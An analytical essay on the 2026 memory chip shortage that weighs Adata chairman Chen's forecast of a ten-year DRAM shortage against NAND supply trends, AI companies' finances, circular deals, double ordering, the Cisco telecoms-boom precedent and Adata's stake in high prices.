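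This makes increasing output fairly cheap. TrendForce expects the industry to spend $29.9 billion on NAND in 2027, 26.7% more than in 2026. Micron alone plans to spend about $25 billion across all its products in half a year. Kou was right that memory makers had neglected NAND, but he seems to have underestimated how much they could produce without building many new factories.

NAND makers also face more competition than DRAM makers. Samsung and SK hynix together had 47% of NAND revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures that 권 cites, while the three leading DRAM makers had nearly 90% of their market at the start of the year. 권 reported five days later that YMTC was already third in NAND, with 14% of shipments. TrendForce observed that the makers investing most aggressively in NAND were YMTC and the partners Kioxia and Sandisk, none of which had DRAM lines. Samsung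 can hold back on NAND investment because it can make DRAM instead if NAND becomes less profitable, an option Kioxia lacks. YMTC can add bits by stacking layers, so it does not need the extreme ultraviolet machines that CXMT lacks, although export controls restrict some of its other tools.

According to TechSpot, YMTC has trimmed its expansion plans only slightly in response to falling demand and has become more flexible on price. Most other suppliers are proceeding as planned. If CXMT's share of the DRAM market grew as large as YMTC's share of NAND, DRAM makers might find it as hard to limit supply as NAND makers do.

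Phone and laptop makers can also cut NAND more easily than DRAM. A laptop with a 512 GB drive works as well as one with a 1 TB drive until the smaller drive is full, but its DRAM can't be cut nearly as far. TrendForce expects manufacturers to keep reducing storage per device in 2027, which would lower NAND demand even if they sold the same number of devices.

The NAND surplus could still turn out to be small or brief. Evertiq says this depends partly on how quickly Chinese cloud providers use up their stocks and whether China relaxes its restrictions on foreign processors. In July, TrendForce said a breakthrough in the use of AI agents could absorb much of the extra supply, because agents need fast SSDs. Lower prices would also help absorb it, since laptop makers could go back to fitting larger drives.

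### Phison's ten-year forecast

Nine months before Simon Chen's interview, Pua Khein Seng, chief executive of another Taiwanese company, Phison, predicted a ten-year shortage of NAND. Phison's shares had risen 67% in the previous month. In Liang-rong Chen's *The Memory Supercycle* (2025), an interview published on 2 October 2025 by Tech Taiwan, a newsletter from the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth, Pua said he expected severe shortages in 2026 and thought supply would be "tight for the next ten years". SemiWiki, which reproduces the opening of the interview, describes Phison as the world's largest independent supplier of NAND controllers.

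3DTested's *Phison CEO claims NAND shortage could last a staggering 10 years* sets out Pua's reasons. NAND makers had slowed their investment from about 2019 because prices collapsed every time they expanded. In 2023 Micron and SK hynix moved a lot of money into HBM, which left even less for NAND. Cloud providers would have to attract users to earn back what they had spent on AI, and users create data that has to be stored. Pua also expected SSDs to replace hard disks. He estimated that they held about 20% of data centre storage and expected that share to reach 80% to 100%.

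Pua was right about 2026 and TrendForce was wrong. A NAND price rose from $4.80 in July 2025 to $10.70 that November, and the steepest increases came after that.

The ten-year part of Pua's forecast looks much less secure. If TrendForce is right, NAND will be in surplus in 2027, about two years into that period. Pua's later forecasts were mostly shorter or vaguer. In November 2025 he said the imbalance would probably last several years. In early 2026, Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported him as saying that chipmakers expected shortages of both DRAM and NAND through 2030. According to Digital Citizen's *Phison Warns NAND Supply Could Stay Tight for Four Years*, he thought supply might need about four years to catch up, because new NAND capacity takes that long to reach mass production. He also told Nikkei Asia, as Taiwan News reported, that very large price increases might not be sustainable.

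However, Pua predicted in *Phison locks in 70% of its 2027 NAND supply* (Han, 2026) that AI demand would surge again after the Lunar New Year in February 2027 and make NAND scarcer. Phison had already secured more than 70% of the supply it wanted for 2027, so he was evidently willing to act on his prediction. TrendForce, by contrast, expects all NAND prices to be falling by the second quarter.

A NAND glut would not show that Chen is wrong about DRAM, because the NAND market has more competitors, no equivalent of HBM and easier ways to add bits. Data centres can also keep some data on hard disks if SSDs cost too much, while a processor has no cheaper substitute for its working memory. A new NAND shortage would not support Chen much either, since it might come from a shift away from hard disks that has nothing to do with DRAM.

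Pua's case is relevant to two steps in Chen's reasoning. The first is that a company that buys memory chips every day can notice a shortage before analysts do. That knowledge covers only the next few quarters, so Pua's success in 2026 is little reason to trust anyone's forecast for 2035. The second is that memory makers have learned to be cautious. Pua made the same claim about NAND, and he was right about the past. TrendForce's early estimate was that capital spending on NAND grew by about 5% in 2026. But the high prices that followed gave memory makers a reason to expand, and TrendForce now expects spending to grow more than five times as fast in 2027.

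## Whether a memory shortage shows that AI is not a bubble

In his interview, Chen said that memory would stay short for ten years and that talk of an AI bubble was premature. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a shortage shows only that buyers want the chips and can pay for them. A data centre that can't get enough memory may be spending money from its customers, or from investors who hope that customers will come later.

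A bubble is investment, or a level of asset prices, that later earnings cannot justify. A current shortage cannot show whether there is a bubble, because nobody can observe those earnings yet. An industry is overbuilt when it has more capacity than customers will use at prices that cover the cost of building it. Bubbles usually leave an industry overbuilt, but an unforeseen recession can do the same. A fall in share prices shows only that investors have changed their minds, as they did about TSMC in July after its record profits.

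As a rough calculation, suppose a data centre costs $100, lasts five years and has to give its owner a 10% annual return. It must then bring in about $26 a year after running costs. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an S&P Global analyst expects technology companies to spend nearly $2 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and 2027 together. On the same assumptions, that investment would have to earn about $525 billion a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of roughly $120 billion a year, before subtracting any costs.

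The comparison is a little unfair, because buildings last longer than five years and the same data centres also run Meta's ad selection and cloud customers' ordinary software. It does show that the investors are counting on a great deal of growth, though it doesn't prove a bubble.

Expensive memory raises the amount a data centre must earn. If memory accounts for 47% of the cost, as TrendForce estimates for 2026, and memory prices have tripled, a data centre that costs $100 today would have cost about $69 before the boom and would have needed to earn $18 a year instead of $26. The shortage that Chen cites therefore makes it somewhat more likely that AI investments will disappoint.

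### How a shortage and a bubble can coexist

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year from its users, raises another $20 billion from investors, and spends all $30 billion on computing. Its cloud provider orders servers, the server builder orders DRAM, and the memory makers run out. The shortage is real, and nobody in the chain has overstated what they need. If the investors stop investing the next year, the company can afford only a third as much computing, even if its users like the product just as much.

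Memory makers depend much more on such buyers than they used to. *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that servers account for 60% to 70% of memory demand, up from around 30% before the AI boom. TrendForce gives servers a lower share of DRAM output, at 51%. If nervous investors caused server orders to fall by a fifth, total demand would fall by 10% to 14%. Some of that fall would only shorten the queue of unfilled orders, but in the earlier illustration, a surplus of just 5% cut the price of DRAM by 39%.

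The shortage is equally compatible with an AI bubble and with an AI industry that earns back everything it has spent. If there is a bubble, the shortage could end because it burst. To tell which is more likely, we have to look at who uses the computing capacity and how they pay for it.

### What Meta and xAI did with their spare capacity

On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a business to sell computing capacity. Meta might charge developers to use AI models running on its machines, or rent out the machines. The news hurt the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI processors, often bought with borrowed money. Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell almost 14% that day and Nebius's 17%. Meta's shares rose more than 10%. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) interprets the plan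 as a sign that too few people were using Meta's AI models to fill the data centres it had built, often with borrowed money.

Tom's Hardware reported that Chen rejected that kind of inference, and his point about individual companies is sound. A company can build more than it needs while the industry as a whole has built too little, and others will then be eager to rent the surplus. If the whole industry has overbuilt, rents should fall and the owners should stop building.

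When Chen spoke, Meta had a plan to lease out data center capacity and some interested customers, but apparently no tenant. Three days earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) had relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, might pay Meta $10 billion over two years. The talks were preliminary, and Anthropic wanted the option to cancel early. No signed deal seems to have become public by early December.

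Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that outside companies asked almost every week to buy computing from Meta at "some premium" to what it had paid, according to TechRadar. He had an incentive to tell shareholders this, so Meta's own purchases are better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* notes that Meta had agreed to pay neoclouds about $48 billion for capacity, and SemiAnalysis found that most of Meta's additional capacity was now coming from other companies. In October Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion. It would be odd for Meta to do this if it had a large, unwanted surplus. But companies also keep building during a bubble, so the purchases show only what Meta believes about demand, and it could be mistaken.

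xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, really did lease out its machines. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, and part of the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. SpaceX had rushed to build the two sites for xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, Musk said that his company didn't need all the capacity in the end.

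The prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all, but either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice. Google also signed a contract with SpaceX, and the two contracts had a combined headline value of $75 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, calculates that the published terms obliged the customers to pay at most about $9 billion of that.

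By October, Anthropic's agreements to rent machines from SpaceX had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Neither side can give notice on the first agreement before January 2027, or on the second before March. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, which suggests it wanted to be able to take the machines back.

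Chen was right on the narrow question. xAI had built more computing capacity than it needed, and another company took the surplus within months and came back for more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $5.0 billion in one quarter for the extra short-term computing it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Anthropic pays more for this computing than for long-term capacity, which a company would not do in a glut.

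Leases like these add little to the memory shortage, though. SpaceX had already bought the DRAM in Colossus 1, so memory makers received no orders when Anthropic moved in. If anything, a company that can rent idle machines needs fewer new ones. The fees are also weaker evidence about the long run than they seem, because Anthropic can leave in 2027. Its ability to keep paying depends on its earnings, and at full delivery it would owe SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

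### What AI companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test because they sell little except AI. The table shows how much of their operating costs their customers covered. The rest had to come from investors, lenders or savings.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Revenue per dollar of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 38 cents |
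| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion | 36 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | 96 cents |

The 2025 figures for OpenAI match those in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its third-quarter loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The $10 billion figure for its third-quarter revenue follows from Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's.

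Anthropic's figures are the best evidence against a bubble. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, after using up $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss was an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules required it to record the $72.4 billion increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. A bubble could have inflated that valuation, but the accounting charge doesn't measure whether Claude makes money.

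One weak point is that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If any of them pay with investors' money, Anthropic is indirectly spending investors' money too. Another is that Anthropic warned that it expected its losses to continue.

OpenAI is in a worse position. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Revenue had hardly grown in two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which Huxiu says is 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year. The company had also cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November had raised only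 about $11 billion.

OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last more than three years at the $40 billion a year that OpenAI expects to use up in 2027. Some of OpenAI's lost growth also went to rivals, and a customer who leaves for Anthropic or Google still needs roughly as much memory. Memory makers would be hurt if all these AI companies slowed down together, but Anthropic's growth up to the third quarter shows no sign of that.

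Investors are still backing AI companies in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic's shares began trading in November and were about 45% above their offer price in early December. This explains how AI companies can keep ordering computing power, but it can't show that they will earn the money back, because one would also expect easy financing in a bubble.

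Nvidia's results have the same limitation. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia's customers are clearly buying, but its revenue is their cost, so it can have a record year while most of them lose money. Nvidia's shares fell 8% on 4 December, after the news about OpenAI, though its chief executive's difficult Senate hearing the day before may also have contributed.

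Companies with older businesses can subsidise AI for longer. Meta's third-quarter revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, and its AI systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see, may well have contributed. But its capital spending rose faster, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion. Even Meta can't keep spending like this for ten years without more revenue or more borrowing.

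### Circular deals and borrowed money

Some of the money returns to the company that invested it. If a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on that provider's computing, the provider reports $10 billion of extra cloud revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

In practice, cloud companies that sell to AI developers also invest in them. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, whose draft prospectus lists planned purchases of $111 billion from Google's cloud business and $110 billion from Amazon's, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Money also flows in the other direction, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon,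 Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers.

A server needs the same DRAM whoever financed it, so the memory shortage is just as real when circular deals fund the demand. Anthropic's customers cover 96% of its costs, so most of the money in its part of the circle evidently comes from outside. The deals are still risky because the same few companies invest in, supply and buy from one another. If one of them has to cut back, it may reduce its investments and purchases at once, and memory makers would lose orders from several companies in the same quarter.

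*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the total planned spending in Anthropic's public prospectus, and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that the plans in an earlier draft depended largely on deals that Anthropic could not cancel. The next year looks affordable, since Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, two-thirds of its revenue for the year if revenue does not grow from its third-quarter level.

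Later years are much less certain. The amended prospectus lists another $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that a party can pull out of. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that, about 2%, to fall due by the end of September 2027. These purchases would keep memory demand growing towards 2030, but many of them depend on money that nobody has lent yet.

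Much of the lending goes through neoclouds. A neocloud signs a long contract with an AI company, borrows against the rent it expects to receive, and uses the loan to buy processors and memory. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a reported deal in which Anthropic would pay the neocloud Nscale $45 billion over six years. This works as long as the AI company pays and lenders trust it to keep paying. When lenders become nervous, they charge more interest or refuse to lend, and the neocloud orders fewer servers.

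A neocloud usually relies on only a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. After Meta agreed to spend another $21 billion, CoreWeave expected no customer to exceed about 35%, according to Particle.news' *Meta Adds $21 Billion CoreWeave Contract To Lock In AI Compute*. Losing a third of its revenue would still be a serious problem for a company with large debts. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on the day of the bad news about OpenAI, which is also a customer. If credit became scarce, memory makers would probably lose orders from neoclouds first, because cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google can pay for many of their servers with profits from other businesses.

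### Double ordering

Even well-financed buyers can order more DRAM than they need. Suppose they need 100 units and memory makers can supply only 80. Each buyer receives 80% of its order, so they all order 25% more next time to try to get what they need. Total orders rise to 125, and each buyer receives only 64% of its order. If they all adjust again, orders reach 156 and memory makers can fill only 51% of them. The actual shortfall is still 20% because buyers' needs haven't changed, but judging by orders it appears to be almost 50%.

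This makes it hard to interpret the statement by Micron's head in Japan that customers were receiving about half of the DRAM they asked for. Customers might need twice as much as they get, or they might need only a quarter more and have learned to ask for extra. In the second case, the unmet demand would disappear as soon as supply caught up, because buyers would cancel their extra orders once they had what they needed.

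Han reports that Chen said in October 2025 that the orders contained no duplicates. He may have been right at the time. The jump in demand had surprised memory makers only two months earlier, so buyers had little time to learn to inflate their orders. Chen can tell whether his own customers are ordering twice, and his suppliers may tell him what they think their customers are doing, but he can't see whether a cloud provider has asked both Samsung and SK hynix for the same chips. After more than a year of rationing, buyers also have much more reason to exaggerate their orders.

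Long-term agreements now discourage this among the largest buyers. Memory makers' very low stocks also suggest that the shortage is real, though their customers could still be holding large stocks.

Memory orders can also be duplicated one step further from the chip factory. An AI company that is unsure how much computing capacity it will get may reserve some with several cloud providers and neoclouds, planning to drop the most expensive. Each provider then orders memory in good faith for a customer that may leave. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX allow this, because Anthropic can give notice in 2027, when it expects more long-term capacity to arrive. There is no evidence that Anthropic has reserved more than it needs. But if many AI companies did so, no memory maker could detect it, and Chen's statement about duplicate orders would not cover it.

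### Cisco and the telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telephone companies and start-ups borrowed heavily to build networks for the internet. Cisco sold them much of the equipment, and by 2000 it could not get enough components to keep up. Customers who were tired of waiting placed extra orders with Cisco or its rivals. Cisco took the orders as evidence of demand and committed in advance to buying large quantities of parts from its suppliers. In December 2000, its chief executive, John Chambers, was still telling investors to expect rapid growth.

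By then many of Cisco's customers could no longer borrow. Some went bankrupt, and others had ordered more than they could use. In the quarter that ended in April 2001, Cisco's sales fell 30% from the previous quarter, to $4.7 billion. The company, which had been short of components less than a year earlier, also took a charge of $2.25 billion for inventory it no longer expected to sell.

Circular finance made the crash worse. Lucent, another equipment maker, had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that used the money mostly to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

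Chen could fairly object that today's largest buyers are much stronger. Meta, Microsoft and Google have enormous, profitable businesses, while many of the telecoms start-ups had heavy debts and little established business. The machines are also in use. Anthropic took over xAI's spare processors almost at once, whereas much of the optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s went unused for years. Micron's take-or-pay agreements also give it protection that Cisco did not have.

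Those contracts move the risk to the buyer. In 2001 Cisco had committed to buying parts, but its customers could still back out. A cloud provider is in much the same position if it has committed to buying memory until 2030 but its tenants can leave on 90 days' notice. If AI companies cut back, the provider would have more DRAM than it needed, and would probably try to sell some of it or renegotiate its contract.

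The dot-com comparison casts the most doubt on Chen's long-term argument. People who said in 2000 that the internet would transform business and daily life were right, and internet traffic kept growing quickly through the crash. Many of the companies that built the networks still went bankrupt, because they had overpaid and borrowed too much to survive until the revenue arrived. Likewise, even if robots, driverless vehicles and AI services spread as Chen expects, DRAM could still be in surplus for several of those ten years.

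## Adata's stake in high prices and Chen's record as a forecaster

Adata earned more in the first nine months of 2026 than in its previous 25 years combined, largely because memory prices rose. Chen therefore has an interest in people believing that memory will stay scarce. Enough time has passed to check some of his earlier forecasts.

### How a module maker profits from rising prices

A module maker buys chips, holds them for weeks or months, then sells them at a price that follows the current market. If prices have risen in the meantime, the module maker keeps the difference.

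Suppose the circuit board, assembly and testing for a memory stick cost $10, and the module maker charges $25 more than the current price of the chips.

| Chip price when bought | Chip price when sold | Price of the stick | Total cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $125 | $110 | $15 | 12% |
| $100 | $150 | $175 | $110 | $65 | 37% |
| $150 | $150 | $175 | $160 | $15 | 9% |
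| $150 | $135 | $160 | $160 | $0 | 0% |

When chip prices rise by half before the sale, the profit more than quadruples. Once prices level off, the profit falls back to $15, even though chips still cost 50% more than before. A 10% fall in chip prices then eliminates it. A module maker that added a percentage to its costs instead of a fixed $25 would earn somewhat more at high prices, but it would still lose most of the gain when prices stopped rising.

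Adata held more than NT$40 billion ($1.27 billion) of inventory at the end of April 2026, about 55% of it DRAM and 45% NAND flash, according to SemiMedia's *ADATA expects memory shortage to continue as AI demand grows* (2026). A 25% price rise would add NT$10 billion to the value of that inventory, before costs and tax. A rise of that size is realistic, since the lower end of Adata's third-quarter price forecast averages about 27% on that mix.

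A 10% fall in prices would cost Adata NT$4 billion, more than its best annual profit before 2024, which was NT$2.36 billion (ADATA, 2024).

Under standard accounting rules, a company values its inventory at what it paid or what the inventory would sell for, whichever is lower. So Adata records a gain from rising prices only when it sells the chips, but it must record a loss as soon as prices fall below what it paid.

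### Adata's stock and profits

In October 2025 Chen said that module makers' results would depend on how well they could stockpile. He wanted to raise Adata's inventory towards NT$20 billion and, Han reports, told his sales staff to sell sparingly and put loyal customers first. Han writes in *Memory boom lifts Adata to record 4Q profit as inventory hits NT$30B* that inventory reached NT$30 billion ahead of schedule. It was NT$36.4 billion at the end of March 2026 and passed NT$40 billion a month later.

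Higher prices account for some of that growth. Contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so NT$40 billion spent in April would have bought fewer chips than NT$20 billion the previous autumn.

Adata's results show how the stockpile paid off:

| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Gross margin | Profit for Adata's shareholders (NT$ billion) | Profit per NT$100 of revenue |
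|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 9.9 | 14% | 0.53 | NT$5 |
| Q4 2025 | 15.8 | 48% | 4.13 | NT$26 |
| Q1 2026 | 26.1 | 56% | 9.53 | NT$37 |
| Q2 2026 | 38.1 | 42% | 10.40 | NT$27 |
| Q3 2026 | 53.1 | – | 12.61 | NT$24 |

The first three rows come from the company's release, ADATA (2026). The second-quarter figures come from 高 (2026), *記憶體威剛上半年賺逾6個股本 營收、淨利、EPS全創歷史新高*, and the third-quarter profit comes from SETN's *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關*. Third-quarter revenue is calculated from Adata's monthly sales reports and was about equal to its revenue for all of 2025.

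News reports often give Adata's second-quarter profit as NT$10.77 billion, which includes the share belonging to outside investors in its subsidiaries. The third-quarter figure of NT$12.61 billion excludes that share, so comparing the two understates the increase. Measured the same way in both quarters, profit rose 21%.

Adata's gross margin was between 11% and 17% in every year from 2019 to 2023, based on the accounts in Stock Analysis' *ADATA Technology Co., Ltd.* At a 17% margin, its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have produced a gross profit of about NT$6.5 billion, but the actual profit was about NT$16 billion. Most of the difference must have come from selling chips for much more than Adata had paid for them.

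But the margin peaked in the first quarter. In the second quarter, revenue rose 46% while operating profit rose only 4%, because Adata was using up its cheapest chips and replacing them at higher prices. The company was still setting profit records in July, when Chen made his forecast.

### Where the gain runs out

Other module makers reached this point sooner. Transcend, another Taiwanese company, earned NT$6.92 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41.8% less than in the second, according to SETN's *記憶體缺貨潮未解！「這大廠」前3季EPS賺62.7元創高 第四季供需成焦點*. Its revenue fell by only 14.6%, but its operating profit dropped from about 75% of revenue to 52%. In *Transcend Information's 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record*, Han (2026) attributes the fall in profit to lower shipments and higher purchase costs. Contract prices were still rising, so Transcend's profit fell during the shortage.

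Innodisk makes memory modules for industrial computers and AI equipment. Its sales rose 15.3% from the second quarter to the third, but its gross margin fell from 65% to 49.5%. SETN's *記憶體大廠Q3營收年增579.9% 目標價卻保守* reports that Innodisk wrote down NT$1.53 billion of old stock, which accounts for about 5.9 points of the fall. Innodisk's rules require it to write down chips that have been in the warehouse for a long time, so the write-down does not prove that their market price had dropped. Higher chip prices caused most of the remaining fall in margin.

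The same thing happened in China. *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that one listed module maker's nine-month profit rose more than 300-fold, but that several of the largest companies earned much less in the third quarter than in the second.

Adata's monthly sales peaked in August at NT$18.93 billion, the sixth record in a row, and had fallen 17% to NT$15.69 billion by November. *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas* (Han, 2026) reports that Adata expected fourth-quarter revenue to be below the third quarter's because customers were adjusting their stocks at the end of the year. To match the third quarter, Adata would need to sell more than NT$20 billion in December, which would be a new record.

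This is a small dip after enormous growth, and customers often run down their stocks before the year ends. But it fits poorly with what Chen said in August, when he described the third quarter as a "new normal" in which AI had begun to replace the old cycle of PC and phone sales, according to 高 (2026), in *威剛7月營收183.8億元「連五月創新高」 看好Q3營運續攀高峰*. Three months later, customers' year-end stock adjustments were enough to reduce Adata's revenue.

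The previous boom shows how quickly a module maker's profit can disappear. The Taipei Times reported that Adata's net profit fell 98% in the third quarter of 2021, from NT$1.55 billion the quarter before to NT$35 million. Its gross margin dropped from 18.2% to 10.5%, and it lost NT$294 million on currency movements and other items outside its main business. A margin of 10.5% was not far below normal for Adata, so losing the extra profit from rising prices, along with the currency losses, was enough to eliminate almost all of its net profit.

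### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of these forecasts came from Chen himself and some from Adata. The outcomes for prices rely mainly on TrendForce's figures.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The DRAM glut will end in the second half of 2022 | The slump deepened and lasted into 2023 |
| October 2025 | Contract prices will rise 20–30% | DRAM rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter |
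| October 2025 | Prices will keep rising into 2026 | They did |
| October 2025 | NAND will be short into the first half of 2026 | It was, and for longer |
| October 2025 | DDR4 will be scarce for two years | Contract prices were still setting records 13 months later |
| May 2026 | DRAM and NAND will each rise more than 40% in the second quarter | TrendForce forecast 58–63% and 70–75% |
| May 2026 | NAND will gain momentum in the second half of the year | The largest rises came in the first half |
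| July 2026 | DRAM will rise 20–30% in the third quarter | TrendForce estimated 13–18% |
| August 2026 | DRAM and NAND will both keep rising through the first half of 2027 | NAND contract prices fell in November |

Chen forecast well in October 2025. He said that in about 30 years in the business he had never seen DDR4, DDR5, NAND and hard disks run short together, and he expected the shortage to be worse in 2026 than in 2025. His forecast of a 20% to 30% price rise was much too low, but TrendForce made much the same mistake.

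Chen also expected the end of DDR4 production at the three largest memory makers to help Nanya and Winbond, two smaller Taiwanese manufacturers. Winbond's later results support the advice he gave in October 2025. StorageNewsletter's *Winbond* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 184.7% higher than a year earlier. The average selling price in its customised memory line roughly doubled in three months, partly because Winbond sold a more valuable mix of products.

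His record on NAND is worse. Adata had increased the share of NAND in its stock by spring 2026 because it expected larger price rises later in the year. In August it expected those rises to continue well into 2027 (Han, 2026, *Adata sees memory uptrend extend into 1H27*). Contract prices fell three months later. By December Chen expected NAND to recover in the second quarter of 2027, according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *威剛陳立白直言「講人話」 2027年DRAM全年缺貨、NAND估2Q回溫* (2026).

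The forecast was wrong about when the rise would end, but Adata might still have done quite well if it sold most of its NAND in the summer. Its sales of solid-state drives reached a record NT$5.03 billion in August, according to SETN's *「這檔」8月營收189.3億！連6月破紀錄 前8月狂殺衝破千億大關*.

While prices were accelerating, Chen and Adata forecast rises that were too small. When the boom slowed, their forecasts became too high for NAND and perhaps for DRAM, although the third-quarter DRAM figure remains uncertain. One would expect this pattern from people who see current conditions clearly and assume they will continue. Such people are useful guides during a boom but are poor at predicting when it will end.

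The 2021 forecast is the only one in the table that predicted when a slump would end, and it was badly wrong. Adata's revenue fell 11.8% in 2022 and another 3.6% in 2023. That is only one failure, and many other companies misjudged the same slump. But a forecast of ten years without a surplus is also a prediction about turning points, because it implies there won't be any. Being roughly right about the next quarter's prices is little evidence that Chen can predict turning points.

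### From two years to ten

Chen's forecasts have also come to cover longer periods. In October 2025 he expected prices to rise into 2026 and DDR4 to be scarce for two years. He mentioned a boom of four years or more, but said this was what customers expected. In June 2026 he expected AI to keep expanding for at least another four to five years. In July he forecast a ten-year memory shortage.

These forecasts do not contradict one another, because they cover different things and "at least" four or five years leaves room for ten. But the forecast period became much longer in nine months, while Adata's quarterly profit rose from about NT$1.8 billion to more than NT$10 billion. Those months provided plenty of evidence that AI companies wanted more memory in 2026 and 2027, but very little about demand in 2034.

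Two statements Chen made in October 2025 make his ten-year forecast harder to accept. He said a new factory takes at least two and a half years to build and bring into production, so new supply could arrive long before 2036. He also said memory cycles had usually lasted 3.5 to 4.5 years. He reasonably thought AI was stretching the current cycle and might disrupt the pattern altogether, but a ten-year shortage would last more than twice as long as an entire ordinary cycle, including the slump.

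### How much the conflict of interest matters

Chen benefits if people believe his forecast. Customers who expect memory to become scarcer have a reason to buy now and accept higher prices, and investors who expect the same have a reason to hold Adata's shares. Eight days after his interview began to circulate, Chen said that buyers had basically no room to bargain and could only find ways to keep buying. That may have been accurate, but a seller would also like customers to believe it.

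None of this makes the forecast false. Factories take years to build, and anyone can check Samsung's construction schedule without trusting Chen. His stake in high prices matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as his 2025 statement that the orders contained no duplicates. It also matters for his claim that analysts underestimate AI demand for the next decade, because he gave few figures to support it.

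There is also some evidence that Chen was not simply talking prices up. He forecast a rise of 20% to 30% just before DRAM prices rose by nearly half, and a chairman trying to frighten customers would hardly have forecast so small a rise. Adata also did not need a ten-year forecast, because it profits when prices rise in the months between buying chips and selling them. If prices stayed high but steady for ten years, its margins would eventually return to roughly their old level, on much larger sales.

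Adata has backed its view with its own money. The inventory it held in April cost more than its total profit from its founding to the end of 2025. Building up that inventory would have been reckless if Chen had privately expected prices to collapse within months.

Adata's inventory, though, only supports a forecast of months, not ten years. Its second-quarter sales used up chips and other inputs that had cost about NT$22 billion, so NT$40 billion of inventory would last about five and a half months at that rate. Adata could buy the same chips whether it expected the shortage to last one year or ten.

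A module maker also has to hold stock to have anything to sell, especially when memory makers are rationing supply. Han (2026), in *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue*, reported that Taiwan's module makers were building up stock for 2027. This suggests that the whole trade expected another tight year, but it doesn't show that any of Adata's competitors shared Chen's view of the 2030s.

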